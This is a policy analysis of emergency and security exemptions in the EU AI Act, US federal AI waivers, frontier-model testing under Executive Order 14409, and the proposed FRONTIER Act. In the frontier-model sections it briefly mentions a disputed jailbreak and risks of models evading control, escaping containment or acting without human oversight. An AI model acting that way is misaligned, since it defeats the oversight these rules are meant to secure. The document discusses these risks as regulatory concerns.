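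| Time limit for asking | 24 hours | No fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| What the application must show | The search is necessary and proportionate | The system meets the Act's technical requirements | Not spelled out, but each search must be strictly necessary for one investigation |
| If refused | Stop; delete data and results | Stop; discard results | Stop; delete linked personal data |
| Record | Notice of each use to two regulators; published yearly totals | Notice to the Commission and other member states | Police file; yearly reports to regulators |

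### Live face recognition

Article 5 allows the police to use live face recognition in public places to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it against an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The last permitted purpose is to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

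Urgency does not add to this list. It only lets the police start before a court or independent authority has approved the search, and before they have registered the system. They must still have assessed the effects on fundamental rights, because the Act makes no exception for that step. A police force that might need the urgent procedure therefore has to do the assessment in advance. This seems sensible, since an assessment written during an attack would be of little use.

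The court must then decide, on objective evidence, whether the search is necessary and proportionate, and must limit how long it lasts, where it takes place and whom it targets. The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for, so they may not scan a crowd to find out who is there.

The 24-hour deadline applies only to the request. Osborne Clarke's text sets no deadline for the court's ruling, so if a judge took three days, the police could apparently keep searching in the meantime. The Act also does not limit how often a force may declare a new emergency. National law could add both limits, since a member state that wants to allow live face recognition must already pass detailed rules on requests, supervision and reporting. In a country without such rules, the ban has no exceptions, even for emergencies.

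### Systems without a finished conformity assessment

Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow an unassessed high-risk system in its own country for exceptional reasons of public security, or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. This permission covers the system itself, whereas permission under Article 5 covers a particular search. In an urgent case, the police or a civil protection authority may put the system into service first and request permission "during or after the use".

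The regulator may give permission only if it concludes that the system complies with the Act's technical requirements, which cover matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 46 therefore postpones the formal procedure but keeps the standard, which makes it stricter than it first appears. It is hard to see how this will work, because if a regulator could establish compliance in a few days, the full procedure would hardly be necessary. The regulator will probably read whatever test results and documents the seller already has. A system with no test results should fail, but by then the police may have used it for days.

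The permission lasts while the seller completes the assessment. The seller must do so without undue delay but has no fixed deadline, so a slow seller could benefit from the exemption for a long time.

Article 46 gives outsiders more power than the other two provisions do. The regulator must inform the Commission and every other member state, which have 15 days to object. If anyone does, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified and can force the regulator to withdraw it. But the notice may leave out sensitive operational data about police work, which could include the facts that made the situation urgent.

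The emergency procedure in Article 46 also appears to conflict with the registration rules. Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a public authority must not use a high-risk system that it finds missing from the EU database, and a new system that has not finished its assessment may well be unregistered. Article 5 allows late registration for urgent live searches, but Article 46 has no similar provision for other systems. A court would probably not let the database rule defeat the emergency procedure, but the text does not settle the question.

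### Searches of recordings

Article 26(10) covers police searches that run faces from stored footage through a recognition system. In any investigation, the police may ask for authorisation beforehand or, even without an emergency, search first and ask within 48 hours.

The deadline is also a weaker protection here than it is for live searches. A computer may take only minutes to search a week of footage, so the police will often have acted on the result well before they ask for approval. Unlike Article 5, the wording of this article does not require the authority that decides to be independent, although a court must be able to review its decision.

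The police need no permission to identify an unknown suspect for the first time, as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a shop's camera films a robber, detectives can run the image through a database without asking anyone. A false match at this stage could do great harm, because it can direct an investigation at someone the police had no other reason to suspect. The police could fairly reply that they have little to show a judge this early, and that courts could not handle a request for every image from every robbery. The Act offers some protection by requiring the police to record each search in the case file and barring them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of a match.

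### When the provisions start to apply

The European Union's amendments of July 2026 left the rules on urgent use unchanged. They added two bans to Article 5, on AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, and neither has an exception for urgent use.

The rules on live identification already apply, but legislators amended the Act to postpone Article 26(10) and other high-risk duties to December 2027. Article 46 is in a different part of the Act and formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it has almost no purpose yet because nobody has to complete the conformity assessment it exempts them from. Until December 2027, the police can adopt an unassessed high-risk tool even when there is no emergency, provided that Article 5 does not ban the use. Because systems already in service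 get a longer deadline, the first urgent cases under Article 46 will probably involve new products.

The postponement also makes it unclear whether the police must already assess the effects on fundamental rights before a live search. Article 5 requires this assessment "as provided for in Article 27", but Article 27 does not apply until December 2027. The better reading is that Article 5 imposes the duty by itself, so the police already need an assessment. A police force could argue otherwise until a court settles the matter.

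### One police operation, approved and refused

Suppose that in January 2028 the police in the railway-station example buy a new live face-recognition system. They have assessed its effects on fundamental rights but have not registered or used it, and the seller has not finished the conformity assessment. National law allows live searches to prevent terrorist attacks. On Tuesday 7 March gunmen attack the station and one escapes. The police have his photograph and evidence that he plans a second attack.

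In one version of events the police search only for him. In the other they also load a general watchlist of 200 wanted people.

| When | Gunman only: approved | General watchlist: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 14:40 | Police start the live search | Police start the live search |
| Tuesday, 18:00 | Detectives search last week's recordings for the gunman | The same |
| Wednesday 8 March, 09:00 | Police apply to the court about the live search, and to the market surveillance authority about the system | The same |
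| Wednesday, 11:00 | No match | The system matches a man wanted for theft; officers check his identity, arrest him and find stolen phones |
| Wednesday, 14:40 | The 24 hours for the court application end | The same |
| Wednesday, 16:00 | The court approves the search until Friday, within two kilometres of the station | The court refuses; police stop the live search and delete its data and matches |
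| Thursday 9 March, 18:00 | The 48 hours for asking about the recordings end | The same |
| Friday 10 March | The market surveillance authority finds the system compliant and informs the Commission and other member states | The authority still has to rule on the system |
| Saturday 25 March | The 15 days for objections end, and the permission counts as justified | The outcome depends on that ruling |

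In both versions the police search for more than 25 hours before the court rules, without missing a deadline. The refusal removes the match with the wanted man, but the AI Act does not specify whether the police must release him or whether a prosecutor may use the phones as evidence. National criminal procedure governs both questions. In a country whose courts readily admit such evidence, the police would lose fairly little from a refusal and would have less reason to keep the watchlist short next time.

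The market surveillance authority could still refuse permission on Friday, and the police would then have to stop and discard every result, despite the court's approval. The court considered whether the police needed to look for the gunman, while the authority examines the system, including how often it confuses one face with another. An urgent search with a new system therefore gets two different checks, and neither has to happen before an arrest.

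### What the police register contains

Residents of the city would not find the system in the public part of the EU database, because police, migration and border authorities use its secure section. Under the European Commission's text of Article 49, even the regulators who can open that section see less than the public sees about other systems. The secure entry omits the seller's description of the data the system uses and how it works, as well as details of any certificate. A police force also does not add the summaries of fundamental-rights and data-protection assessments that a public authority would normally add. If the seller has decided that a police tool in a listed area is not high-risk, the entry omits the ground for that decision. Regulators can ask for the seller's reasons, but they first need to suspect that something is wrong.

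Secrecy about a particular investigation is easy to defend, because a suspect who knew which cameras the police were searching could avoid them. It is harder to justify leaving a summary of the police's own assessment out of the secure section, which the regulator is allowed to open.

The arrangement also causes a minor practical problem for the police. They must not use a system they find missing from the database, but the Act does not list them among those who may open the secure section. They will presumably have to ask the seller or a regulator whether the system is registered.

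### Waivers in American civilian agencies

The 2025 memorandum for American civilian agencies, M-25-21, does not provide for authorisation after the fact, because the Chief AI Officer must make a written finding before a waiver. But the two grounds for a waiver, increased overall risk and an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, cover more than urgent cases, so an agency could cite the second for a system it plans to run for years.

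Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, considers the standard broader and more permissive than the one it replaced. The change is probably smaller than that suggests, because the earlier memorandum, M-24-10 of 2024, already allowed waivers on both grounds. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* also stresses how much survived, including the Chief AI Officers, their council and the agencies' AI governance boards. Unlike its replacement, M-24-10 also let the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) grant an extension of up to a year for a particular use, which agencies could not grant themselves.

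Langevin reports that some Chief AI Officers are career officials with their own staff, while others are temporary or combine the job with unrelated duties. No government-wide rule sets minimum qualifications or resources for the post. An officer who is also responsible for rapid AI adoption, or who has nobody to check a risk assessment, is in a weak position to refuse a colleague's request.

Agencies' waiver procedures also differ. The Department of Homeland Security requires its Chief AI Officer to consult other relevant officials and base each waiver on a written risk assessment of the system and its context. The General Services Administration, which manages shared technology and purchasing for the government, sends requests to both its Chief AI Officer and a board of senior leaders. The Chief AI Officer co-chairs that board, so the two reviews are not fully independent. When Langevin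 compared the agencies' plans in March 2026, the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still writing its rules for granting, refusing and revoking waivers.

The US public record should be better than the European one. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* and Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* both describe a duty to publish waivers, and Hunton adds that they must be published with a justification. But the duty applies only where the law allows, so an agency with police or border functions may be able to withhold the waivers that outsiders most want to see.

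M-25-21 requires an agency to stop a use that does not comply, but unlike the European provisions, it does not require the agency to discard what the system has already produced. If an agency's waiver lapsed after it had used an untested model to flag benefit claims for fraud, it would have to stop using the model, but the flags would stay in the files and the people affected would have to appeal.

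### Pilots

According to Langevin, M-25-21 introduced the exemption for pilot programs. An agency can use it without finding that testing would cause harm or delay, but must still follow the minimum practices where practicable.

Exempting pilots makes sense because an agency often can't learn how a system performs in its own offices until some staff have tried it, and a full impact assessment for a two-week trial with ten volunteers would be excessive. But a pilot has no fixed time limit, the agency doesn't have to apply for approval later, and no one can refuse the pilot afterwards. The memorandum also doesn't require the agency to show at the end that it learned anything. An inspector general criticised the Department of Homeland Security's social media pilots for this problem in 2017.

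OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list pilots in their public AI inventories, along with systems that are in development, in full use or retired. They must also list AI that a contractor developed or that is part of a larger application. An outsider can compare inventories from successive years to see whether an agency still calls the same system a pilot. This doesn't work for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, which the reporting duty doesn't cover.

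### How many waivers have agencies disclosed?

Langevin looked for existing waivers at four agencies, whose compliance plans date mostly from September and October 2025.

| Agency | Existing waivers | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Undisclosed | None given |
| General Services Administration | Undisclosed | None given |
| Department of Labor | Expects none | Not applicable |
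| Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | Expects none | Not applicable |

She gives no total for the government, and four agencies are a small sample, since at least 57 had appointed Chief AI Officers by July 2024, according to Brookings. The timing of the plans also limits what they can show, because agencies had until April 2026 to document the seven practices and many had no pressing need for a waiver in autumn 2025. An agency that expected none then may have granted several since. The plans are even weaker evidence about extensions under the 2024 memorandum, which had already lapsed.

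"Undisclosed" could mean that an agency had no waivers, had not yet published them, or believed the law let it withhold them. The distinction matters most for Homeland Security, whose AI affects travellers, migrants and criminal suspects. The department says it tracks waivers in its AI inventory, so later inventories are a better source than the plan.

Inventories have been unreliable in the past, however. Langevin cites a 2023 study that found nearly half of federal agencies had failed to publish a required inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning. If an agency publishes no inventory, the absence of a listed waiver does not show that it complied. The same study could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that the main federal AI policies required.

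Even a complete list of waivers would be hard to interpret on its own. An agency can also avoid the seven practices by calling a system a pilot or concluding that it isn't high-impact, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. The Department of Labor may expect no waivers because it will test everything, or because it will classify few systems as high-impact. To tell which, an outsider would need the number of waivers, pilots and high-impact systems at each agency, with the reasons for each waiver. Even then, the outsider couldn't calculate how often officers refuse requests, because agencies have to publish only the waivers they grant.

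OMB is best placed to fill part of this gap, because every agency must report its waivers to OMB. A published table of waivers by agency, practice waived and reason would show whether they are rare, whether a few agencies account for most of them, and how many officers renew them year after year. Until such figures are available, critics who call waivers a loophole and officials who call them exceptional both lack good evidence.

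### How often have European police used the urgent procedure?

There is even less public evidence on urgent live searches in the EU. The police must notify two national regulators of each use. Those regulators report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals. But member states were still choosing their national authorities, according to a 2026 review of the Act's bans in the Council of the European Union's document register. Some of the bodies that should collect the figures may therefore not have been in place for the first year or more.

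Enforcement has also been slow. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the bans took effect, no regulator had announced any action under them. The Forum says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, while the review gives August 2026, probably because the Act's rules on fines started on the earlier date and regulators' powers to investigate on the later one. The lack of action is weak evidence of whether the police complied, because the bans' first year ended in February 2026, about six months before regulators could use their full powers.

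The yearly reports must include the number of decisions that courts and authorities made on requests, and the results, but Osborne Clarke's text does not require separate figures for urgent and ordinary requests. The Commission could ask for these in its reporting template. Without them, the reports will not show whether the police use the urgent procedure only in true emergencies or routinely. Regulators could also compare the number of uses the police notified with the number of requests courts received. If there were many more uses than requests, some searches might never have reached a court, though one permission could also cover several uses.

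The reports on searches of recordings are due only after December 2027. They go to regulators, and the European Commission's text of Article 26 does not require anyone to publish them. A police force may also combine several deployments in one report, which could hide how often it searched before asking for permission.

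## What do rules for testing frontier models leave out?

The rules described so far mostly govern particular uses of AI, such as a police search. Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, instead govern the developer, often before anyone knows how customers will use the model. Exempting security uses from these rules is harder because a bank, an intelligence agency and a student may all use the same model. Lawyers can still dispute whether the EU AI Act's security exclusion covers general-purpose models. American rules and bills have instead left out certain models and risks, and officials have kept much of the remaining testing secret.

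### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

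Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer, because the 30 days come before this limited release.

The order does not set out what happens if the tests reveal a dangerous ability. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one anyway without a statute. But the clause applies only to that section, so officials keep the powers they already have under other laws, and the administration restricted two models ten days later.

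The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the order's voluntary design could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear which organisations should do the technical work.

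### How voluntary is the review?

In early June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos, its most powerful class of models. Three days later the administration imposed an export restriction, and the company shut down access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, the restriction was based on concerns about "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials and the company also disagreed about a possible jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit.

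The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the directive a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact, and raised the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. A California judge later found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company in that dispute, which makes the suspicion more plausible. But her ruling concerned a different decision, and the directive seems to have involved a real technical disagreement. The ban had ended by early August, according to a headline linked in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

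OpenAI had a milder experience. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, the company confirmed it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It added that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". This seems right for the few companies at the frontier, because although the order sets no penalty for refusing, the government has shown that it can take a model off the market by other means. An ordinary licensing system would at least include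 published criteria and a way to appeal.

### Secret tests and secret rules

Under Executive Order 14409, national security is the reason for evaluating frontier models, whereas security agencies usually cite it as a reason to avoid outside evaluation. This rationale affects what testers look for and who learns the results.

The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. A model that gives bad medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly could pass, because nobody would be testing for those faults. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from making AI safe to protecting AI and the country from attack. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes a slightly wider focus that includes other national-security concerns, but even that would leave out most of what civilian rules cover.

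There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. If the test questions were public, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores unreliable. Publishing detailed results might also show attackers what a model can do. Soon after the order, the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the benchmarks might never become public.

But the government has also withheld the framework, which sets the procedure. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House confirmed it had met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in the document or who had seen it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same on 13 October, when it was also unclear which models the framework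 covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The case for secrecy is much weaker here, because rules about who must submit a model and how to contest a decision don't help hackers.

Secret testing can still find defects, but it does little for the other aims of evaluation. A hospital that buys a covered model cannot learn how the model performed in testing, and a developer cannot check whether officials held a rival to the same threshold. Under the order, even developers see the assessments only "as appropriate". The National Institute of Standards and Technology's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

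The choice of the NSA is also a problem because, although it has the expertise to judge a model's hacking ability, it conducts cyber operations and might want to use that ability itself, up to a month before anyone else outside the company could. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but any such limits are in the unpublished framework or in private agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

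### The exemption for open-weight models

Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people who described it to reporters in early August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Ramkumar reports that it covers only American companies' closed models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. Companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

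The executive order does not distinguish open from closed models. Officials appear to have added the exemption when they wrote the framework. They didn't publish the framework, so they have given no official reason for the exemption.

The best argument for exempting open models is that, as Dahlkamp and colleagues report, they are not yet as capable as the top American models. Dahlkamp and colleagues also report that the administration wants to avoid rules so heavy that the United States loses the technology race to China. Chinese developers of open models are unlikely to submit their work to the NSA, so a review would slow only their American competitors. The 30-day procedure also suits companies that can release a model to a few partners first, and such a release makes little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to download.

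A check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities, because an open release can't be undone. Anthropic could shut down Fable within days because the model ran on computers the company controlled. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, neither the developer nor the government can recall the copies. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further.

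The gap in ability between closed and open models is also short-lived. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models trail by about half a year on cyber tasks. If that holds, a skill that leads the NSA to examine a closed model this winter could appear in a freely available model by the summer, without any review.

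The argument that open models are less capable also has a logical weakness, because the framework's capability threshold would already exclude weak ones. The exemption matters only for open models strong enough to cross the threshold, and those are the models for which a review would be most useful. Defenders of the exemption could reply that the threshold is secret, and that the exemption saves small developers from having to ask whether they have crossed it. That is a real benefit, but a published rule of thumb could provide it too.

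Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report that draws on the American press, adds that open models might have to undergo review later if they make a breakthrough. If so, the exemption is closer to a deferral. But someone would have to notice the breakthrough before the developer released the model, and an exempt developer has no obvious duty to report it.

### The White House accord

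On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The accord led to firmer deadlines on 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A Reuters report, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

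The accord reaches some companies that the August framework probably missed, such as Meta and SpaceX, which may have no covered model, and Nvidia, which develops open ones. It also adds auditors from outside the government, whereas under the framework the government does the testing. But these auditors review a company's internal controls, and they could approve those controls without examining an open model's hacking ability. They are also due to start a month before the minimum standards. The commitments are voluntary, so a company can drop out without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a promise to the president.

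### What the FRONTIER Act would leave out

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would turn much of this into legal duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a risk-based national framework. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer's duties increase with its size over the previous three years.

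| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also undergo assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

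Most of these duties depend on the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk". The bill defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading control. The definition therefore doesn't cover mass surveillance, whoever conducts it.

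The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The exclusion applies only to those risks and doesn't exempt any model or customer from the rest of the assessment. If the Pentagon used a model to help plan air strikes, the developer would not have to assess the risk that a lawful strike killed more than 50 people, but it would still have to assess whether terrorists could use the same model to make a biological weapon. The exclusion would therefore remove only a small part of the evaluation for a model on general sale, but it could cover most of the foreseeable uses of a version built only for the armed forces.

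Some exclusion of this kind makes sense, because an AI company is in no position to decide whether a military operation is justified. But the wording does not separate intended harm from error. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack can be lawful even if it kills civilians because of a reasonable mistake. A model's tendency to confuse hospitals with barracks could therefore fall within the exclusion, even though evaluation should find defects like this. The bill also does not name anyone to decide beforehand whether an operation will be lawful, so a developer would probably accept its customer's word.

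The duty to report incidents is slightly wider. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, whether or not the risk counts as catastrophic. A developer would have to report either one even if it happened on a military network. But it could report only incidents it knew about, and Anthropic, for example, could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude. The agency would have no duty to report, because the bill regulates developers and not users.

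### Confidential deployments and redactions

The bill would require a developer to publish a report with its risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new model. The developer could defer publication if it deploys the model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security", but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, by the time it does so. The deferral would end when the developer first deploys the model without such obligations.

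Suppose a company trains a special model for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Under Secretary would receive a report on day one, which is much more than the EU AI Act requires for a system that only the armed forces use. But if the company never sold the model to anyone else, the public would never see the report, because the deferral has no time limit. The report could also leave out risks from lawful military operations. If the Pentagon was only trying out the model, there might be no report, because giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deployment. Like the similar exception for pilots in civilian agencies, this one has no maximum length.

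When a developer publishes a report, it may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redaction, keep the redacted text for at least five years and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. This secrecy exemption is well designed because a regulator can compare the two versions and see whether the company has used national security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

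The bill is less clear about what the Under Secretary could do next. Federal law officers and participating state attorneys general can object that a redaction in the six-monthly assessment of a very large developer is too broad, and the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. The bill sets out no such procedure for ordinary model reports, though the Under Secretary may issue rules on redactions. Journalists and the public cannot start a review in either case.

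Auditors could also have trouble with classified work. A company may restrict its annual auditor to protect national security, for example by banning note-taking. The licensed verifier has stronger rights because the company may restrict it only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier must describe any material limit in its report. But the bill does not provide for security clearances, so a verifier without one would probably never see a classified model despite these rights.

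### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop or restrict a developer's model in an emergency, before officials have finished establishing the facts. The emergency exemptions in the EU AI Act instead let a user start using a system before a check is complete.

To issue an order, the Secretary must conclude that the development, deployment or internal use of a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this step, with a written explanation, if the danger is too close.

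| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Written finding with facts and reasons |
| Length | At most 45 days | 90 days, renewable without limit on fresh findings |
| Notice to Congress | Within 3 days | Within 3 days |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |
| Court review | Only certain constitutional claims until a final order | Federal district court in Washington |

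A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, but may choose the hearing officer. A company's model could be off the market for up to 45 days before a court could consider an ordinary challenge. If the provisional order lapsed without a final order, a court might never consider it, and the public might never learn why the model was withdrawn. The Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, which prevents the most obvious abuse.

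Forty-five days is a long time in an industry where companies replace their best models every few months. But if a judge paused an order on the first day, someone might use the released model to help attack a power grid. The bill's compromise is defensible if Congress makes good use of the notices it receives. The notices go to four committees and can include a classified annex, so members could see evidence that the public could not.

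The bill's procedure would be clearly better than the one used for the June restriction on Anthropic. Critics complained that the June directive had no standard, whereas an order under the bill would have to describe the danger, set out the conditions for lifting the restriction and identify any corrective action that could remove the risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued the same month that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. The bill only partly provides for third-party assessment. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary can issue an order without any outside assessment.

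The bill is less certain to prevent a repeat of the June directive. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any restriction imposed for that reason in any other way. But officials could cite a different reason, such as a foreign customer's access to sensitive technology. The stated reasons for the June directive included both a general concern about technology and a specific security flaw, so a court would have to decide which was the real reason.

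The emergency power would largely not apply to government users. The bill does not count the risks of lawful federal activity as catastrophic, so they could not justify an emergency order. An order may also apply only to particular people or uses, so the Secretary could stop the public from using a model while letting the Pentagon keep it. That might be reasonable if the danger came from criminals, but less so if the model itself was escaping control.

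### The proposals in Congress

None of this was law in early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925 and records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He also wanted to add rules on containing models, following an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. There is no sign that the committee vote took place. Committee approval would not have guaranteed a vote by the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

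*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks on a separate bill between Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and senior Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering whether to require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. They were also considering letting the government block unsafe releases, with companies able to challenge those decisions in federal court. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

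The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so it is impossible to know whether they planned an exemption for federal uses. Other senators had narrower or competing plans. One would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The top Democrat on the Commerce Committee later released her own framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

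Outside groups focused on how strong the duties would be. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined a coalition that wrote to the Senate on 16 September. The coalition asked for mandatory, independent evaluation before both public release and internal use, and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. It did not mention exemptions for government uses in the letter, although such exemptions could weaken the independent evaluation it asked for.

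S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and bar them from releasing an advanced model unless they complied. The bill provides for classified testing and appears to have no general exemption for lawful federal activity. It therefore relies on secrecy, whereas the FRONTIER Act excludes a category of risk. For security uses, secrecy is the better choice in principle because the Energy Department already handles nuclear secrets and could examine a risk that an ordinary auditor could not, although the public would learn little from the tests.

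### State laws and federal contracts

State laws already contain some of the exemptions in the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, in nearly the same words as the federal bill.

California had a better reason for this exclusion than Congress has. Under the US Constitution, a state cannot directly regulate the federal government, so a state law on military operations would probably fail in court. A similar argument holds that EU lawmakers lack authority over national security. Congress does have authority over the Pentagon, and could require it or the developer to assess the risks that the state law leaves out.

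SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so the scope of this exemption depends on the contract's terms. A company could comply with both a clause that permits "any lawful use", like the one Hegseth ordered, and a duty to publish a safety plan. But a clause that forbids the company to disclose a classified model might well conflict with a duty to publish a report on it. The Pentagon could therefore widen the exemption without California's approval by writing stricter confidentiality terms.

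The FRONTIER Act handles the same conflict better. It has no general clause on federal contracts, and its deferral for confidential deployments applies only if the Under Secretary receives the report, so someone outside the contract sees the assessment. The federal bill is also stricter on redactions than California, which requires a developer to justify them and keep the full text for five years, but not to send that text to a regulator automatically.

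New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* that New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These auditors might still have no access to classified federal work, since a state cannot grant a federal security clearance.

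The U.S. House bill would override much of this. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. A state might be able to argue that the word "new" exempts duties it already imposes, but the bill doesn't settle the point. States could still regulate their own purchase and use of AI.

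The override has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law. The federal duties to publish a risk plan and hire an auditor would begin up to a year later. The six-monthly assessments would begin later still, because the government would first have to license the verifiers. If the courts read the override broadly, a state duty that now binds California's developers would stop applying before its federal replacement began.

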